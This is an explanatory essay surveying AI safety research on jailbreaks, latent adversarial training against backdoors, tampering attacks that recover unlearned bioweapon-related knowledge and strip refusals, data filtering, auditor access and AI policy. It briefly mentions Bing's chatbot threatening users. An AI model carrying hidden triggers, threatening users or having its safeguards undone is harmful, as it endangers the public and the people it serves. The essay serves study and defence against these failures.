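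Even with a good definition of harm, nobody can test every input. There are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe, and new kinds of attack keep appearing. In 2023, Shah, Pour, Casper and colleagues showed that prompts can jailbreak a model, or get around its safety training, by having it adopt a persona. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds instead of from its labelled source. It also found that the degree of this confusion inside the model predicts whether an attack will succeed.

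### Training against internal disturbances

Developers usually respond to a discovered attack with adversarial training: they find inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them. This often does little against attacks of a different kind. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, disturbed the latent activations instead of the input. Their method solves a min-max problem:

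min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The first part of the network, f, turns an input x into latent activations, and the second part, g, turns those into an output. The loss L measures how far the output is from the right answer y. The inner step finds the disturbance δ to the latent activations, no larger than ε, that raises the loss the most. The outer step adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss despite that disturbance. Some disturbances correspond to no possible input, so the model is partly trained against activations that could never occur. But an unknown trigger also has to act through the latent activations, so this training might block its effect even if no one finds the trigger.

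Latent training often worked in an image classifier. It improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar types of attack and for patch trojans, but only 1.5% more for object trojans. In a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. In the chatbot Llama-2-7B, latent training removed trojans better with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings of either method entrenched the trojan. Results also depended heavily on which layer the researchers disturbed, and they found no principled way to choose ε.

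Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the inner step more specific, so that it looks for the disturbance that best produces a particular bad output, such as compliance with a harmful request. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the success rate of the most effective of six types of attack from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for plain refusal training. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about 2.5 percentage points; refusal training alone did not lower it. On the older Llama-2, the method matched or beat an earlier form of adversarial training on nearly every measure with less than a seven-hundredth of the computation.

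The gains against backdoors were larger. In five models with hidden triggers, ordinary training on preferred answers did little to weaken the backdoors and strengthened one of them. Adding latent disturbances to the training greatly weakened all five backdoors and lowered general-knowledge scores by less than one point. The researchers needed a rough idea of the bad behaviour but did not need to know the triggers.

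Unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest, held up less well. Sheshadri and colleagues took models that had unlearned potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge and retrained them repeatedly on two examples. On average, the models regained 74.7% of the lost performance without latent training and 59.9% with it. Since two examples were enough to restore much of the ability, it had probably remained in the network.

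### Tampering as a test

Testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly it can behave. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used model tampering, which means changing a model's weights or latent activations, to find out what it can still do despite its defences. Engineers similarly test a structure with more load than it will have to bear. Tampering directly measures the risk from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers also wanted to know whether it could reveal risks from prompts that nobody has yet invented.

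The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and saved eight versions from each, which made 65 models with the addition of one public model. They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with five input-based attacks and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks disturbed activations, one deleted weights, and three fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further). The researchers measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 0.25.

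A model that has forgotten everything would pass such a test, so the study also scored usefulness:

unlearning score = [(W₀ − W₁) − (U₀ − U₁)] / (W₀ − 0.25)

W is the result on the hazardous-biology test, and U is a weighted average of the results on three general tests. The labels 0 and 1 mark values before and after unlearning. Representation rerouting, which scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces, lowered W from 0.70 to 0.26 and U by only 0.01. Its score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. The table gives the best version from each method.

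| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
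| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

In tests that used only prompts, representation rerouting appeared to remove almost all of the knowledge, but tampering brought it back to 0.66. The only method that resisted tampering also reduced the model's conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12. Contrary to what Sheshadri and colleagues had found, latent adversarial training brought no benefit here. Random misdirection did better without it in all three biology columns.

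Che and colleagues report that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo every unlearning method that preserved the model's usefulness, although their appendix also lists a few runs of 25 to 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on biology papers without hazardous content recovered more than 25 percentage points. Those papers could hardly have taught the model the missing material, so this seems the clearest evidence in the study that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

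The evidence is decent but weaker for the study's second use of tampering, as a warning about unknown prompts. Three principal components explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks did across the 65 models. So a model's weaknesses are largely shared between attacks, and an evaluator can learn much from a few well-chosen ones. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that the researchers outside the institute had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative estimate of what prompts can extract, usually erring towards overstatement. Other tampering attacks, such as deleting weights, were better at predicting which models would be most vulnerable.

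Most of the 65 models are successive snapshots of eight training runs on one 8-billion-parameter model, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. The unlearning experiments also cover only one field of knowledge, and most tampering results gave little information about results on a different biology test from the institute. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation. For a model whose weights stay private, a cautious estimate may also be much too pessimistic. These tests require white-box access, which is part of the group's case for giving it to auditors.

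### Leaving the knowledge out

Lynch, Guo and colleagues, including Casper and Hadfield-Menell, had already called for tougher tests in "Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs" (2024). One of their ideas is to check whether a model that no longer shows certain knowledge in English still shows it in another language. In 2025, Barez, Fu and colleagues, again including Casper, wrote a paper on the open problems in unlearning. Besides being easy to undo, unlearning can damage other abilities and is difficult to evaluate. It is also hard to say what a model should forget when the same knowledge of biology can be used for both medicine and weapons.

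In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text to keep them from learning harmful knowledge. Casper worked on this at the UK AI Security Institute, and Hadfield-Menell was not an author. The filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list, and a small classifier then selects which flagged documents to remove. The strongest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8 to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

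Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so earlier studies may have counted some skill at multiple choice as knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also changed the test. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that hides the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version with hidden options.

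The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not affect them either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). Adding false biology to the training data did not clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them.

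Filtering does not stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models did well when a question came with a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when fine-tuning and supplied text were used together. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up without specialist documents. They concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could run more. Getting good data may be a greater obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The models were weak for their size, so the result may not carry over to stronger ones.

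### Refusals under a wider range of attacks

Most developers still rely on training models to refuse harmful requests. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Casper but not Hadfield-Menell, tested how well refusals in 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters survive nine tampering attacks. They tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a broken model may comply with a harmful request without being able to help.

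Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under its worst attack. That includes five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with special defences, one of them latent adversarial training. The most effective defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general-ability score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Tuning defences against a deliberately weakened attack helped more, lowering one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same defences failed against the full-strength attack.

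Larger models do not seem to be more resistant either. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under the same attack that brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83. So the vulnerability that Che and colleagues found in one small model extends to other model families and larger sizes, at least for refusals.

TamperBench's published results do not cover filtered models, so they do not test the main claim of *Deep Ignorance*. There is some reason to want an outside check, because the figure of 10,000 fine-tuning steps for filtering comes from the team that built the filter. A 2025 review led by Casper, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other researchers' attacks put the state of the art at several hundred.

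## Contracts, disclosure rules and access for auditors

People who invent a defence have reason to report the test that makes it look best, and AI companies have similar reasons to describe their products favourably. Members of the group have therefore also worked on the incentives and laws that affect developers. Much of this work draws on economics and contract law, which Hadfield-Menell first drew on at Berkeley.

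### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI system's objective to an employment or supply contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" states no exceptions, but neither side means that the supplier must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

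Reward functions have gaps like those in contracts, often for the same reasons. Nobody can think of every contingency, and careful drafting takes time and money. Courts cannot verify some facts, just as designers do not know how to turn some goals into a reward that a system can learn from. People sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, and a designer might likewise plan to revise a reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so researchers should design systems on the assumption that the reward is wrong somewhere.

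Contracts between people work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. A pea supplier, for example, knows what the buyer would think about a hurricane even if the contract doesn't mention one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can draw on the same shared background. In "Legible Normativity for AI Alignment" (2019), written with McKane Andrus, they added that even "silly rules", which benefit nobody directly, can help a group by showing its members whether others will enforce the rules that matter.

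The analogy between employees and AI systems is imperfect because employees have interests of their own, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that once a system optimises a reward that differs from what people want, a conflict of interest exists whatever its origin. This seems right, but the analogy is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for solving it. A system that uses social norms to fill gaps must first learn those norms, which brings back the original difficulty of learning what people want.

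### Contracts between machines

Contracts may also help when several AI agents each pursue their own reward. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents sign binding agreements to transfer reward to one another. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Under the contract, anyone who defects transfers 3 to the other player. The table gives one player's reward.

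| Player's choice | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without the contract, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. The contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. (If both defect, the payments cancel.) Any payment above 2 would have the same effect. Both players can see that signing leads to 3 each and refusing to 1 each, so selfish players will sign.

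The paper's main theorem extends this to any game in which the players observe everything that happens. One player proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. If the available contracts are flexible enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the players' total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

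A high total can still be divided unfairly. In the example, the proposer could also demand a signing fee of 2. The other player would then end up with 1, the same as it would get by refusing, and the proposer would get 5. In the theorem's proof, the proposer always takes the whole gain. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because the total may then fall short of the best possible. Limiting the size of transfers may also reduce the total.

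Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight learning agents. In Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but they earn nothing for cleaning it. The contract gives an agent reward for each piece of rubbish it removes. In another game, an ambulance can give reward to the cars ahead for letting it through. Contracts generally outperformed both selfish training and "gifting", in which agents may give reward away but cannot commit to doing so in advance.

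Standard learning methods struggled with contracts in Cleanup when there were four or eight agents, apparently because agents settled on a contract before they had learned how to behave under it. The researchers therefore trained agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then let them learn what to propose. In the three more complex games, this did at least as well as training a single controller to run all the agents, except in a two-agent game with so much space that the agents hardly got in each other's way.

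The researchers built the payments into these agents' rewards, so the agents could not break a contract. They also designed each game's contracts by hand, after working out which behaviour was worth paying for. If the agents belonged to different companies, someone would have to observe what they did and collect the payments. Contracts are therefore a promising tool where one operator runs all the agents, such as a fleet of robots, but they solve much less of the problem elsewhere.

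### Making silence expensive

Observing what happened is also the main difficulty in regulating AI companies, since they usually know more about their systems' faults than users or regulators do. Contract law has a kind of rule for such cases. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because nobody had warned it of them. This gives customers who could suffer unusually large losses a reason to say so in advance. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named this kind of rule a penalty default. It applies unless the parties agree otherwise, and lawmakers deliberately make it unfavorable to the better-informed party so that this party will disclose what it knows.

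*A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation for AI Systems* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applied the idea to AI developers. Suppose a developer knows of a fault that has a 20% chance of causing $10 million of damage and would cost $1 million to fix. If the developer is liable only for harms that outsiders could have foreseen, keeping quiet costs it nothing. If the law instead presumes that a silent developer is liable for everything, keeping quiet costs $2 million on average, so disclosing and fixing the fault is cheaper.

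A developer might respond to a penalty default by deliberately not looking for faults, so the rule works best if it also punishes avoidable ignorance. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Algorithmic Regulation*, a master's thesis that Hadfield-Menell supervised, Yew (2023) considers rules that reward developers for making harm easier to foresee.

Yew, Casper and Hadfield-Menell have also worked on two harms. "Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists" (2023) tested how well image generators copy individual artists, which matters for copyright disputes. "Video Deepfake Abuse" (2025) argues that companies' choices predictably shape how people misuse video generators.

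### What auditors need to see

Disclosure is more useful if someone can check it. As far as the public knew in January 2024, companies that invited outsiders to audit their leading models mostly let them do little more than send inputs and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compared this level of access with the alternatives.

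| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | That a fault exists, if the auditor happens on an input that triggers it |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | The same, with more efficient searches |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune | How the system behaves under stronger attacks, which abilities lie dormant, and sometimes why it fails |
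| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results and details of deployment | Whether a fault came from the data or the method, and what the developer did about it |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' political views. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations and look for flattery, but finding none is only weak evidence about how the chatbot will behave in other conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model has no basis for the flattery. Finding no trace would therefore be much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter, provided the auditor's method can reliably detect such traces when they exist.

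Interpretability tools remain unreliable, as the group's experiment with planted faults showed, so fine-tuning is a better argument for white-box access. The later tampering experiments found knowledge that prompts had missed, and an auditor could not have run them without access to the weights or a fine-tuning service.

Outside-the-box access is less technical but may be just as useful. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Knowing which tests a developer has already run also lets an auditor spend time on different ones.

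Companies object that auditors might leak a model or trade secrets, and a stolen model could also endanger the public. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- The developer can keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's white-box tests remotely. Auditors could first develop those tests on a mock model.
- Auditors can work at the developer's offices, in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.
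- The law can impose confidentiality and independence on auditors, as it does in finance.

Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level employees already pose. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies often recruit from one another. But remote access is still hard to design, because some results that look harmless, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let an auditor reconstruct the model. Someone would therefore have to settle disputes about individual requests.

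*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on what black-box access can do. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it carries less risk than stronger forms. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in use. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so the two positions are compatible. Black-box tests may be enough to check whether a hiring tool treats applicants equally, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a model has no dangerous knowledge. Every audit should at least report what access the auditors had, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Casper also co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which surveys the technical tools that regulators and auditors still lack.

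### Counting what companies disclose

The AI Agent Index records how much companies already publish about their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Casper, Luke Bailey and others produced the first edition, which included agents from academic groups. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer agents in more depth. Casper was one of its two senior authors, and Hadfield-Menell was not involved.

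The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. An agent had to be publicly available, useful for general tasks without requiring programming skills, and able to pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, and at least one other author checked each entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

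Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow tools | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results, and the researchers could document outside testing for only three. Only four agents had safety documentation specific to the agent. Disclosure varied widely between companies. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in only one.

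A missing entry does not prove that a company ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own on the agents, and they excluded safety work on the underlying models, arguing that planning, memory and tools create risks that tests of the model alone can miss. Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish tests. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the count measures disclosure about agents and probably understates how much testing has taken place.

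Nine agents had published scores on tests of ability, but many of them had little safety documentation. Staufer and colleagues see this as a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general safety principles but are selective about sharing the evidence others need to assess the risk. They suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory.

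### How much evidence a law needs

Lawmakers disagree about whether they know enough to regulate AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, because major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They recommended studying marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also recommended a blueprint matching possible future findings to policy responses, so that people who disagree about what will happen could still agree on how to respond to each possibility.

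Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. Industry also funds much of the research. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades demanding more proof, and Casper and colleagues worry that calls for evidence could again be used to delay regulation.

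Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they regard it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

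They list 15 such measures, including government institutes that study AI, registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 in place and another five in part. Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one, a government institute. No jurisdiction they examined had adopted their proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documentation with that of its competitors.

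That last proposal is meant to counter companies' incentive to avoid recording the dangers of their products. Lawyers warn them against writing these down because an opponent could use the documents in court. If the law requires such records and lets others examine them, a developer that ignores a known danger leaves evidence of having done so. As with a penalty default, the developer then does better to deal with a problem than to hide it.

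Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that 15 requirements would be a heavy burden. They answer that process rules are generally less burdensome than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements. The second is that the information could lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work.

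The second answer is convincing. The first is weaker for smaller companies, which have made no such promises, and some items on the list involve more than paperwork. An independent assessment with white-box access, for example, brings the security problems described above. Casper and colleagues would limit many of the duties to systems whose development exceeds a certain cost or amount of computation. Bommasani and colleagues had complained that no solid evidence supported the thresholds then in use. A badly chosen threshold matters much more for a ban than for a registration rule, where the worst result is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms.

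Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani and colleagues for not disclosing that five of their 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later acquired a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended more transparency, a possible registry of capable models and reporting of harms after release, although they wanted more study of who should disclose what. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote their article, was also one of the leaders of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report counts theoretical prediction and scientific reasoning as evidence, as well as observed harms. It therefore concedes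 one of the main points in *Pitfalls*, that lawmakers need not wait for harm to occur before they act.

Casper and Rishi Bommasani also helped write the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Casper contributed to the interim version in 2024 and the full report in 2025. Later in 2025, Casper, Bommasani, Hadfield-Menell and others wrote "Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management", which describes what researchers still need to solve to manage the risks of open-weight models.
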